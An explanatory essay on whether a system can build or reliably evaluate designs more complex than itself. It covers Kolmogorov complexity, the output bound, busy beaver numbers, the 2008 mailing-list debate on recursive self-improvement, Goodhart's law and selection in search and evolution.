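# Whether a system can reliably evaluate designs more complex than itself

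## What makes one design more complex than another?

A computer program can take another program as its input, so programs can test, score and choose between other programs. Compilers and virus scanners do this every day. Whether a system can still do this reliably when the design is more complex than itself, whether it was given the design or built it, seems to be an open question in the theory of computation. The question also has a long history in arguments about machines that improve themselves. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes an acute form of the problem, in which an initial agent decides exactly what its successor will look like, although the successor will be far more intelligent.

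Part of the trouble is the word "complex". In the essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that it brings to mind a huge machine full of gears, and that it also names a mathematical quantity that has little to do with gears. People use it for at least three things: how long a design's shortest description is, how long the design takes to compute, and how capable it is. These can move in opposite directions. (A design, here and below, is any finite description of a system that someone could build or run, usually a program.)

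### Description length

The mathematical quantity is the length of a description. A program is a finite string of bits that a machine reads and carries out. Some machines are universal: give one a description of any other machine, followed by a program for that other machine, and it produces whatever the other machine would have produced. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares the trick to a self-extracting archive, a file that carries its own decompression program at the front. Now fix one universal machine U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x and halt:

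K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently came to the idea of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A design can be written as a string of bits, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity.

The definition depends on the choice of machine, but only up to a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the argument with two programming languages. A LISP program can print x by containing a Java compiler and, as data, the shortest Java program that prints x. So the LISP complexity of x exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler, and the same reasoning works with the languages swapped. The two complexities therefore differ by at most a constant C that depends on the two languages but not on x.

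The constant C can be very small. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, presents very compact interpreters for a minimal programming language. The International Obfuscated C Code Contest (IOCCC) hosts one that takes 650 bytes in the C programming language, so a description in that language need never be more than about 5,200 bits longer than one in Tromp's. Written in its own language, the interpreter takes 232 bits. But the theorem does not limit the size of the constant, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that it can be arbitrarily large, which matters most for short strings. One can even design a universal machine so that a chosen string has a one-bit program. A comparison between a design of twenty million bits and an evaluator of ten million therefore still holds after a change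 between ordinary languages, but one between 400 bits and 300 probably does not.

K measures the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A million zeros have a very short program, consisting of a loop and the number 1,000,000, which itself takes 20 bits to write. The first million binary digits of pi look patternless, but a short program can compute them, using about 20 bits to specify where to stop. Computing ten million digits would take only a few more bits. For a million coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that lists every flip.

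The "almost certainly" comes from counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits. There are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) programs shorter than n − k bits, which is less than 2^(n−k), and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^k has a complexity below n − k. With k = 20, fewer than one in a million million-bit strings has a program that saves more than 20 bits. Shen gives the example of a software company that advertises a compressor guaranteed to shrink every sufficiently long file to 90 percent of its size, which is impossible. By this measure, the most complex strings of a given length look like noise, and so do nearly all strings.

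No program can compute K(x) for every x. In principle, we can estimate it from above by running all programs shorter than x in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has output x and halted so far. This estimate never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x). But at any given moment some shorter programs will still be running, and in general nobody can tell whether one of them is about to print x or will run forever. Ordinary compressors such as gzip give a faster but cruder upper bound. File size is therefore a poor measure of complexity, since a design that fills a warehouse of disks may have a description of a few thousand bits that nobody has found.

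### Length, running time and capability

Chess shows how the three meanings of complexity differ. A perfect chess program is easy to describe. It follows every possible line of play from the current position to its end, then works backwards to find a move that forces the best result. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, calculated how long this would take. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120 lines of play. A machine that examined one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its opening move.

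A program that plays perfect chess by exhaustive search would still be short. ChessBase's *The world's smallest chess engines* names two programs under 2 kilobytes, about 16,000 bits, that play by all the rules. Exhaustive search needs only the rules and a loop, not chess judgement, so a program of roughly that size should be enough for perfect play.

Shannon also considered a "dictionary" that lists every possible chess position, about 10^43 of them, with the right move beside each. If every entry instead held a random legal move, the dictionary would still give its move after one lookup, but it would play terribly. Its Kolmogorov complexity would be at least on the order of 10^43 bits, making its shortest description more than 10^38 times as long as the perfect player's.

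If the same dictionary were filled with correct moves, it would have just as many entries and looking up a move would be just as fast. Yet its complexity would fall back to about that of the short program, because a short program could write out the whole dictionary, given an enormous amount of time. Someone who couldn't play chess would have no quick way to tell which dictionary was which, even with the two side by side.

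Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, raise the same difficulty about a real system. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned from the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, without studying human games. The rules and algorithm are simple to describe, but the resulting networks are large and play at superhuman strength. By Kolmogorov complexity, those networks contain hardly any more information than the rules and the algorithm (provided that the random choices in training came from a short seed). Finzi and colleagues think this measure is wrong for such cases because it sets no limit on the observer's computing time. For an observer who cannot rerun the training, the networks contain a great deal of new information.

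Capability is the hardest of the three to define. Yudkowsky's rough standard, which will do here, is what a system can get done in the world in a given time. K doesn't measure that. Some measures come closer, including logical depth (the time needed to compute an object from a program close to its shortest one) and sophistication (the length of the part of the shortest description that states structure rather than random detail). *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) motivates both with two strings that K cannot distinguish: n coin flips, and a table that records which programs shorter than n bits ever halt.

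### Evaluators and what they can miss

An evaluator is a program or agent that accepts, rejects or scores designs. A successor is a system that another system builds, approves or hands over to. A closed system is deterministic and receives no input or random bits after it starts. Yudkowsky's example is a program that simulates an evolutionary tournament among artificial organisms and prints the winner. The output bound, a theorem about what programs can produce, implies that the winner is no more complex than the tournament's code plus a constant.

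An evaluator is sound for a property, such as never crashing, if it never accepts a design that lacks that property. It is complete if it accepts every design that has it. Each is trivial to achieve alone, since an evaluator that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The difficulty is in achieving both while always reaching a verdict.

For some properties, no evaluator that always returns an answer can be both sound and complete. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. This is the halting problem. An evaluator that runs a program and accepts it when it halts is sound and complete for halting, but it never returns an answer for programs that run forever. No evaluator can accept every program that runs forever without also accepting some that halt.

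The busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, quantifies this. Its value for a given program size is the number of steps taken by the longest-running program of that size that eventually halts. Radó measured size by counting the internal states of a Turing machine, a simple standard model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. With two symbols and a blank tape, the values for one to five states are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. For six states, the known lower bound is a tower of exponents too tall to write down. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson proves that the function eventually exceeds every function that a program can compute. He also shows why no program can compute even an upper bound on it. Given such a bound, one could solve the halting problem by running any machine for that many steps and concluding that, if it was still running, it would never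 stop.

A short design can run for a very long time. There are about 17 trillion five-state Turing machines, so 44 bits are enough to specify any one of them. One of these machines appears chaotic for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into an endless loop.

That machine was one of the obstacles to proving the fifth value, which the mathematician Allen Brady predicted in 1990 would never be proved. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* by determining, one by one, whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Since no universal test for halting exists, they wrote many partial tests, called deciders, and passed each machine through a pipeline of them. They proved that the deciders never give a wrong verdict, using Coq, software that checks every step of a formal proof. But no decider can settle every case. The pipeline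 left thirteen machines undecided, and people had to prove individually that each of those runs forever. Evaluation of an undecidable property can't get much better than this, with no wrong answers but some cases left over that need new ideas.

Proof assistants rest on formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a program can list every theorem, one by one. Examples include Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, and the standard axioms of set theory. Any formal system that can express statements about programs can be used to build an evaluator, which searches through the theorems and accepts a design when it finds a proof that the design has the property in question. The evaluator is sound if the theorems are true, and how close it comes to being complete depends on what the system can prove.

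### What "reliably" can mean

By the strictest definition, a reliable evaluator is never wrong about any design. The halting problem rules this out for some properties, and impossibility proofs about evaluators usually use this definition. A test engineer would accept an evaluator that is rarely wrong on typical cases.

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, showed that for one common kind of Turing machine, whose tape has a left end, a fast test settles whether almost every program halts. The test runs an n-state program for at most n steps and checks whether it halts or runs off the end of the tape before it revisits a state. As n grows, the share of programs that the test settles approaches 100 percent. The test works because nearly all programs fail trivially by running off the end of the tape. Until a random program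 revisits a state, its head moves left or right with equal probability, and such a random walk eventually runs off the end.

The proof also fails for tapes that are infinite in both directions. Hamkins and Miasnikov concede that this is unsatisfactory. They add that if every text file with a syntax error counts as a C++ program that does nothing, then almost every C++ program does nothing. The significance of a high score on typical designs therefore depends on which designs count as typical.

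The designs that matter are seldom typical, because someone searched for them. For example, a search for programs that run for a long time before halting will find programs on which the n-step test gives no verdict, because a program with n states that runs for more than n steps must revisit a state. The most demanding practical reading of "reliably" is therefore that an evaluator is rarely wrong on the cases an optimizer selects, including when the optimizer selects them using the evaluator's own scores.

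*Embedded Agency* discusses Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimize it. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but a team chosen on height alone will play worse than that trend predicts. If an evaluator's average error over a trusted pool of designs is at most c, then the expected overestimate for a design chosen at random from the top fraction f by score can, in the worst case, be as large as c/f, since all the error may be in the top-scoring designs. For the top 1 percent this bound is 100c, and it grows without limit as f approaches zero.

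Optimizing for a score doesn't always harm the true goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimization as keeping only the cases whose score exceeds a threshold, and then raising the threshold. As the score rises, the true goal reaches its maximum in one regime but falls to its minimum in another, which the paper labels strong. The scores look equally good in both. A system that searches for a successor using its own judgement is optimizing in this way, so the error rate of that judgement on ordinary designs is weak evidence of how accurately it has judged the successor.

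## Why might a system be unable to build or test something more complex than itself?

When a closed system designs its own successor, everything in the design must follow from the system's own code, which limits how complex the design can be. A theorem called the output bound states this limit, and since at least 2008 people have used it to argue that AI systems cannot make themselves more intelligent. The theorem is correct and has a short proof, but the argument against self-improvement also needs other premises, which are much weaker.

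### The output bound

Shen (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Kolmogorov Complexity*, states the theorem for computable functions, meaning functions that a program can compute. For any such function f there is a constant c, which depends on f but not on x, such that

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + c

whenever f(x) exists. To prove it, take the shortest program that outputs x, and put in front of it a fixed piece of code that runs the program, collects x and applies f. The combined program outputs f(x). It is longer than the shortest program for x only by the length of the fixed code, so f(x) has a description of K(x) + c bits, and its shortest description can't be longer than that. Shen also calls this property the conservation of information.

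For self-improvement, let x be the code of a program p that takes no input, and let f be the operation of running a program and returning its output. If p outputs a design q, then

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

Since f is the same operation for every p, the same constant applies to all builders and designs. The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter, and Tromp's interpreter is only 232 bits long.

If p also reads an input y, then K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(y) + c. This bound assumes that programs mark their own ends, as real programming languages do according to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025). Without such markers, a description of the program and its input must also specify where one ends and the other begins, which takes a few extra bits, growing with the logarithm of the length.

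A builder with a complexity of ten million bits and no input therefore cannot output a design with a complexity of twenty million bits. It can output a design that is twenty million bits long, or even twenty trillion, if that design can be described in not much more than ten million bits.

### The argument against self-improvement

In June 2008, Matt Mahoney asked SL4, a mailing list about the future of AI, whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and also gets better at making improvements (Mahoney, 2008, *Is there a model for RSI?*). He excluded simulated evolution with a fitness function that someone else had chosen. He also excluded agents that receive outside information on how to improve, because self-improving agents "have to figure it out for themselves".

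He listed arguments on both sides. Among those against, he wrote that a Turing machine "cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity", and that an agent able to "reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent" would already be that smart. With the missing steps filled in, the argument is:

1. A program cannot output a program of greater Kolmogorov complexity than its own.
2. A more intelligent program has greater Kolmogorov complexity than a less intelligent one.
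3. So a program cannot output a program more intelligent than itself.
4. An agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.
5. So an agent cannot reliably test a more intelligent agent either.

Mahoney did not state the link between intelligence and complexity, but a theorem about complexity has no bearing on intelligence without it.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, tries to avoid relying on complexity and argues by contradiction. Suppose a program R cannot solve some problem X, but modifies its source code and can then solve it. The modification could count as part of R's process of solving X, in which case R was already able to solve X, which contradicts the assumption. Yampolskiy concludes that R cannot make any modification that would let it solve X. He repeats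 the proof in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*.

A version of the argument posted on Twitter in 2023 defined intelligence as accuracy of prediction. Let p1 be a program with Kolmogorov complexity k1 that predicts its observations with some accuracy. A more intelligent program p2 would predict more accurately and would therefore need a greater complexity, k2. But if p1 can write p2, then p1 is a description of p2, so k2 can exceed k1 by at most a constant. On this view, Kolmogorov complexity rules out recursive self-improvement.

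### Von Neumann's critical size

The mathematician John von Neumann had reached the opposite conclusion in lectures in 1949, before anyone had defined Kolmogorov complexity. He argued that machines above a certain size can build others that are more complex and more capable than themselves. He noted that it seems a builder must be more complicated than the machine it builds, because it has to contain a full description of that machine and instructions for assembling it, yet living things have descended from much simpler ones. To resolve this contradiction he proposed, in words Yampolskiy quotes, "a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". He guessed that this size was in the millions of elementary parts.

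According to *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), von Neumann began studying self-reproduction to find machines that could get past this "complexity barrier". His design has a constructor that builds any machine from a description on a tape, a copier that duplicates the tape, and a controller that operates both. If the tape describes all three parts and an extra device D, the machine builds an offspring with D, which the parent lacks, so the offspring has more parts and can do more.

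This doesn't violate the output bound, because the parent already carried the description of D on its tape. By "complication" von Neumann meant the ability to do difficult and involved things, which he admitted he could not measure. This ability can increase from parent to offspring while the length of the shortest description stays almost the same.

For decades, AI researchers' learning programs had improved for a while and then stalled, so researchers came to call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall responds that one could also have argued that self-reproduction was impossible because no engineered factory had ever reproduced itself, but cells do it.

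### A machine that outputs a more complex machine

The first premise of Mahoney's argument is false as stated. Peter de Blanc posted a counterexample to the list a week later, which *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes in full. His machine outputs a copy of itself with the model number increased by one, so machine 1 builds machine 2, machine 2 builds machine 3, and so on without end. These machines are all different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than machine 1, so some machine in the line must be more complex than machine 1. If machine N is the first such machine, then machine N − 1 is no more complex than machine 1, and it outputs a machine more complex than itself.

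McCabe accepted the counterexample and pointed to the correct theorem, which includes a constant. Each machine can be slightly more complex than the one that built it, by up to c bits. It might seem that n generations could then add n times c bits. But anyone who has machine 1 and the number n can reproduce machine n by running the line of descent for the right number of generations. Writing M₁ and Mₙ for the two machines,

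K(Mₙ) ≤ K(M₁) + K(n) + c

and K(n) is at most about log₂ n, the number of binary digits in n. A million generations can therefore add about 20 bits. A line that had produced one generation every nanosecond since the Big Bang would by now have gained roughly 90.

The complexity doesn't grow steadily either. Bédard's example is a tower of exponents made of k twos. This number is enormous, but its complexity is at most log k plus a constant. A machine whose model number is a tower of ten twos is therefore simpler than nearly all its ancestors.

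Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, a reply to arguments of this kind, needs the same correction where it states that no closed system can ever increase in Kolmogorov complexity. The state of a closed system after t steps can be about log₂ t bits more complex than its initial state, because a description of the later state has to include when to stop. Yudkowsky's example of an evolutionary tournament avoids this problem because its code already fixes the number of generations. The correction is far too small to support the argument Yudkowsky was attacking.

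### Mahoney's formal model

In September 2008 Mahoney announced that he had written a recursively self-improving program, which he called "rather trivial", and a draft paper defining what such a program is. As Yampolskiy describes the definitions, a goal is a function G that scores every possible output. P(t) is the output of a program P after t steps, or 0 if it hasn't finished. P has the goal G if its score has no maximum and, at least from some point on, never falls as t increases. One program improves on another if both have the goal and the first scores higher at some running time, subject to a further condition on the long run. When P receives the special input −1, it outputs the code of its successor. P₁ is a recursively self-improving program if this produces an endless sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, ... in which each program improves on the one before.

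Mahoney proved that the complexity of Pₙ is O(log n), so it grows no faster than a constant multiple of log n. As with de Blanc's machines, this is because P₁ and n are enough to reconstruct Pₙ. Yampolskiy infers that this kind of self-improvement is possible in theory but could yield only very little knowledge in practice.

That inference depends on measuring knowledge by description length. Suppose the goal is to output a large number, and program Pᵢ outputs i times t, where t is the running time. On the input −1, it prints its own code with i raised by one. At any running time long enough for both to finish, P₁₀₀₀ scores a thousand times as high as P₁, but its complexity is only about 10 bits greater. The theorem limits the complexity of the programs but not their scores. Similarly, a program that lists the theorems of a formal system may have proved a billion of them, but describing its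 list takes only the axioms, the rules and a count.

Mahoney's definitions also covered too much. *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) reproduces an exchange in which Denis objected that there is no real difference between a program that rewrites itself and one that changes its data. Mahoney agreed, and wrote that under his definitions a self-improving program was no different from an ordinary program whose results get better with more time. He then looked for a narrower definition, in which the agents use only information available at the start and know both the goal and how to test their progress towards it. He was willing to count books on how to write books under this definition, but not evolution, education or economic growth. He still did not know how to express the difference as a property of Turing machines.

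### Does greater ability require greater complexity?

*Complexity and Intelligence* describes the most promising link between ability and complexity, which comes from the halting problem. A program that can correctly determine whether each machine up to size N halts must itself have a complexity of about N or more. This is because a second program could use the first to find all the halting machines up to size N, run each of them to the end, and then run for one step longer than the slowest. The second program would halt later than every halting machine up to size N, so it must be larger than N. But it consists of the first program, the number N and a short fixed part, so the first program can't be much smaller than N.

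Yudkowsky argues that the theorem does not show that a system can solve more problems by becoming more complex, or that a closed system therefore can't improve. The theorem gives only the minimum complexity a solver needs, and a program can have that much complexity without being a solver. For example, storing a million coin flips makes a program about a million bits more complex but no better at mathematics.

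The theorem is also a poor predictor of what a program of a given size will actually achieve. It allows a Turing machine with 500 states to determine which machines of nearly 500 states halt. People have so far done this for machines of up to five states, and Yudkowsky writes that he would "drop dead of shock" if a 500-state machine did it for all machines of up to 50.

He also argues that small programs can produce very capable systems. Suppose someone spends a couple of months writing a 400-bit program that simulates a universe on a computer with unlimited memory and speed. Life evolves there, develops science and spreads between galaxies. After an immense time, the program displays a problem across the whole universe, with instructions for answering and a warning that a wrong answer will destroy everything. The civilization's Kolmogorov complexity is only about 400 bits, far less than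 that of the programmer, but it would be much better than the programmer at solving the problem.

This does not conflict with the theorem about halting. Other 400-bit programs may produce equally vast civilizations, or something stranger, and the first civilization may have no way to find out whether those programs ever halt. Yudkowsky accepts that if the known laws of physics are true, a self-improving mind without senses shouldn't be able to find the busy beaver value for 100 states. He doubts that humanity's descendants would ever get beyond about 20 states, even with infinite space and time.

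He doesn't think senses would help much with mathematics, either. A closed system with unlimited memory could write out every experience it might have, and its reaction to each, without becoming more complex. If reading a certain proof would convince it, it could have imagined reading that proof. A light in the sky might flash the correct answers to halting problems, but the system would have no reason to trust the light unless it had been built to.

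This part of the reply holds only for a system with unlimited time. A mathematician may need an hour to read a proof that would take longer than the age of the universe to find by trying every possible text. So observation can be an excellent way for a real system to learn mathematics, even mathematics it could have deduced in principle. Yudkowsky allows that a mind running on a laptop might be more limited in practice.

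The 2023 version, about prediction, drew similar replies. A better predictor can be much simpler than a worse one. To predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon, one program might store a hundred measured positions and draw straight lines between them. Another might store the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and compute a parabola. The second program is shorter and more accurate. Mistakes can also be expensive to describe. A program that updates its beliefs perfectly from a simple starting assumption can be short if computing time is free, whereas a flawed reasoner may make different mistakes in every situation, and an exact description of it has to include them all. (Shane Legg did prove that a predictor must be complex if it is to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, but a predictor can improve without having to meet that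 standard.)

The argument becomes valid if we assume that p1 is the shortest program that reaches its level of accuracy. Any program that predicts better also reaches that level, so it must be at least as complex as p1. If it is more complex by more than the constant, p1 cannot write it. But hardly any programs satisfy the assumption. An AI system that people wrote or trained is very unlikely to be the shortest possible program with its abilities, so a successor could be both simpler and better. And even the shortest program might reach its level of accuracy by writing and running better predictors.

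### Producing and testing a better system

Without the premise about complexity, we need another reason to believe that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yudkowsky compares this claim to the idea that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist".

The claim seems plausible because "can solve" has two meanings. Suppose that one AI system builds another, and the second proves a theorem. In a sense the first system has also proved the theorem, by building the second. If "can solve" has this broad meaning, then Yampolskiy's program R could solve X from the start, and his assumption that it couldn't was false. His proof then shows only that whatever a program's products achieve counts as its own achievement. But people usually mean what a system can do as it is now, in a reasonable time. In that sense, R may be unable to solve X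 at first, then rewrite itself and solve X, without contradiction.

Kolmogorov complexity leaves out running time, so it can miss large differences in ability. With the same short random seed, AlphaZero after one game against itself and AlphaZero after 10^20 games have practically the same complexity, because their descriptions differ only in the few characters that specify the number of games. But if there is no time for more training, the second is a much stronger opponent. A system that builds a faster version of itself makes the same kind of gain.

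To show how much a system could gain from speed alone, Hall considers a human-level AI ten years after its invention, running the same software on hardware a thousand times as fast. This assumes that computers keep improving as they had before. The AI could take a college course in ten minutes and write a well-researched book in two or three hours. Hall tries to separate speed from what a mind could ever learn, but finds it hard not to regard such a system as strictly more powerful than a human. McCabe makes a similar point about quantity, noting that a billion PCs can do much more than one PC even though they have nearly the same complexity.

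The output bound doesn't restrict testing. An evaluator receives the design as input, so it doesn't have to contain the design or be able to produce it. Its output may be a single bit, for accept or reject. The only remaining support for Mahoney's claim about testing is the intuition that an evaluator must be as intelligent as the system it judges.

Five days after his first message, Mahoney considered an exception. In *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) suggests that agents could test their offspring on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. His examples include finding the two prime factors of a very large number, proving theorems that a machine can verify, and finding a smaller program that outputs a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. An agent might also play chess against a modified copy of itself, with the loser dying. But the copy might cheat. Chess is also finite,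 so the agents would eventually play perfectly and could not improve further.

Larger and larger factoring problems would avoid that ceiling. Mahoney objects that there are "no provably hard problems", and that we believe factoring is hard only because many people have failed to find a fast method. A system that succeeds has therefore shown only that it is slightly more intelligent than the people who failed. He adds that choosing a set of hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

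His objection is too strong as stated, since mathematicians have proved that some problems require enormous amounts of time. It does apply to problems whose solutions are easy to check, because whether any of these are hard to solve is the open question known as P versus NP. But an evaluator can learn from the test without a proof that the problem is hard. Suppose it has tried for a year to factor a number, and a new system returns two factors within an hour. The evaluator can multiply them in a fraction of a second and be certain that the new system did something the evaluator could not. This refutes the general claim that only an equally capable agent can test a better one.

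Factoring is far from an adequate test of intelligence, because a system may be excellent at it and poor at everything else. Many important abilities also don't produce answers that are as easy to check. Mahoney gives the examples of winning an election and making a blockbuster film, where the judges are large groups of people who may together be more intelligent than any individual. He asks how anyone could use such a test to detect an intelligence greater than all of humanity's.

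His last proposal was that a parent and its modified child should set each other problems and fight to the death. He expected it to fail because random changes make most children less intelligent than their parents, and the contest would not measure intelligence accurately enough to compensate. If he was right, the obstacle is that the test is noisy, and experiments with self-improving programs are needed to find out how noisy such tests are.

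### What a successor cannot deduce

Part of the original argument is correct. Suppose someone flips a coin a million times in a closed room and writes down the results. A system outside the room doesn't have the results, and it can't build a successor that has them, however intelligent the successor is. The record almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, so by the output bound a closed system of half a million bits can't output it. Even a short program can print every possible record of a million flips, but it can't identify the correct one.

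*Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of a program that contains the true laws of physics. It might be only about 500 bits long and still simulate the whole universe, including the Earth. A program that prints only the Earth would have to be far longer, because it must also specify where in the universe the Earth is. A system can get that information by looking at the stars, but not by thought alone.

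In his first message, Mahoney estimates that about 10^7 bits of genetic information produce a human brain that can learn 10^9 bits of knowledge. If these estimates are roughly right and what a person learns can't be compressed much, then about 99 percent of that knowledge has to come in through the senses.

This restricts closed systems, but nearly every AI system people use receives input. McCabe thought this made the whole issue moot, since the input to any real device is hugely complex. An AI system can also improve without new facts, by drawing new conclusions from what it already knows or by running more copies of itself. When it does need new facts, it can read data it has access to but has never examined, or build a successor with better instruments to gather them.

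## Can a short program find or judge a design longer than itself?

The output bound limits what a program can print, but not what it can read. For example, a program can check whether a list of numbers is in ascending order by comparing each number with the next and rejecting the list if any pair is out of order. The same few lines of code work for ten numbers or ten billion, although a longer list takes more time to check and more memory to hold.

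Many useful evaluators are fixed programs that can handle inputs longer than themselves. Tromp's 232-bit interpreter can run programs of any length. A proof checker is also a fixed program. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes one that reads a proof one formula at a time. It accepts a formula if it is an axiom, or if some formula F and the formula "F implies this one" both appear earlier in the proof. Otherwise it rejects the proof. The number of steps grows at most with the square of the proof's length, so a proof ten times as long takes up to about a hundred times as long to check.

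Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, add the examples of finding a protein configuration with the lowest possible energy and writing code that passes unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. In each case a known function f(x, y) can score any candidate solution y to a problem x. A thousand lines of tests can correctly reject a program of a million lines. Accepting a program is less reliable, because the tests cover only the inputs that someone chose, and there are properties that no small evaluator can certify for every design.

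### Judging a design and finding one

An evaluator 10,000 bits long, or about 1,250 characters of text, can read and run a design that is a billion bits long and almost impossible to compress, then give a verdict on it. The design is 100,000 times as long as the evaluator.

The same evaluator can also be used in a closed search, where a short loop generates every possible string in order of length, passes each one to the evaluator, and prints the first one it accepts. The search is just the evaluator and the loop, so whatever it prints has a complexity of at most roughly 10,000 bits. The output may still be a billion bits long, for instance if the evaluator rejects everything shorter, but it will have a short description. The search will therefore not print the incompressible design that the evaluator would have accepted from an outside source.

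The search gains little by continuing to the nth string that the evaluator accepts, just as de Blanc's machines gained little over n generations. To reach a particular incompressible design of a billion bits, the search would need an n with nearly a billion binary digits, so anyone who could supply n would already have the design in another form.

Complexity rises much faster when random bits come in from outside. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines an outsider making a few million random changes to the organisms in his simulated tournament. An exact description of the system would then have to list the changes. If the outsider had instead followed a compact standard of what is good, the description could just state the standard. So random changes add the most complexity, and a search that uses them needs some way to keep the few that help.

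### How many bits selection adds

Suppose a random source generates a million candidate designs and the evaluator picks the best. Naming one candidate out of a million takes log₂(1,000,000), or just under 20 bits, so the choice adds at most 20 bits. If each winner is the starting point for the next million candidates, 1,000 rounds of selection add at most 20,000 bits. The final design may have a complexity of a billion bits, but nearly all of them came from the random source.

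AI developers use the same procedure with language models, under the name best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to a question, a reward function scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied how far this moves the answers away from what the model would otherwise write. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, takes the ratio of each answer's probability with selection to its probability without, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers. They proved that the divergence is at most

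ln n − (n − 1)/n

in units of natural logarithms. For a million answers this comes to about 18.5 bits, slightly less than the simple count. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact, but the true figure can be far lower. If a model has only two possible answers, equally likely, and one is better, then selection can never add more than one bit, however many samples it chooses from, because nearly all the samples are duplicates.

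These bits measure how unlikely the result would have been without selection, which isn't the same as its Kolmogorov complexity. An evaluator that selects strings with more zeros can, over many rounds, turn a random string into all zeros. This takes many bits of selection but lowers the string's Kolmogorov complexity.

How much a search can achieve with 20 bits of selection per round depends on whether the evaluator can recognize partial progress. If a lock opens only for the complete password, guessing a 100-bit password takes about 10^30 attempts, which is infeasible. If the lock also clicks after each correct block of 20 bits, each block takes about a million guesses and the whole password about five million, so the same 100 bits of selection become feasible when made in stages.

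### Natural selection

Natural selection follows a very short rule, roughly that whatever reproduces more becomes more common, but its products are long. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with one of four possible letters, so it could hold up to 6 billion bits. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that much of this sequence is to some degree random and that it probably contains far less information than the maximum. They count only how much selection changes the probabilities of the outcomes. If selection fixes particular letters at n places, it has contributed 2n bits. Letters at places where selection has no effect don't count, and a second population evolving under identical conditions would probably end up with different ones.

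According to an old argument, these bits can build up only at a limited rate. If two parents have 16 children and only two of them reproduce, selection has cut the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is 3 bits. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a general version he first derived in 1995, in which a species with N offspring per pair gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation over the long run. The physicist David MacKay disagreed. In his model, a sexually reproducing population with a genome of G bits can gain around √G bits per generation, or about 10,000 for a genome of 10^8 bits. Worden replies that MacKay's model lets each gene add to fitness separately, whereas a chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works.

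Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound that partly explains the disagreement. The information gained per generation is at most the population size times a measure of how much fitness varies between individuals (or twice that, if selection acts on both parents). Very strong selection on one gene variant yields as little as one bit per unit of variation, while weak selection can yield up to as many bits per unit as there are individuals. The stricter limits came from models that left out chance. Weak effects can also add up across genes. In one of their simulations, which had 40 individuals with 1,000 genes each, selection biased every gene by less than a tenth of a bit but maintained 88 bits in total. The speed limit therefore depends a lot on the model, and one bit per generation doesn't hold for all of them.

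Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate how much meaningful DNA selection could protect from copying errors. He arrived at 25 megabytes for humans, but his own simulation failed to reproduce the result, and he advised readers not to cite the calculation. Scott Aaronson made a point in the comments that is more useful for the present question. Suppose someone develops software in which many bits are random, many others follow mechanically from earlier bits, and the developer can choose a bit only K times. In one sense the software contains at most K bits of meaningful information. But a person reading the code might find that far more than K of its bits, possibly all of them, do something useful, because a few well-chosen bits can make a large amount of random material work.

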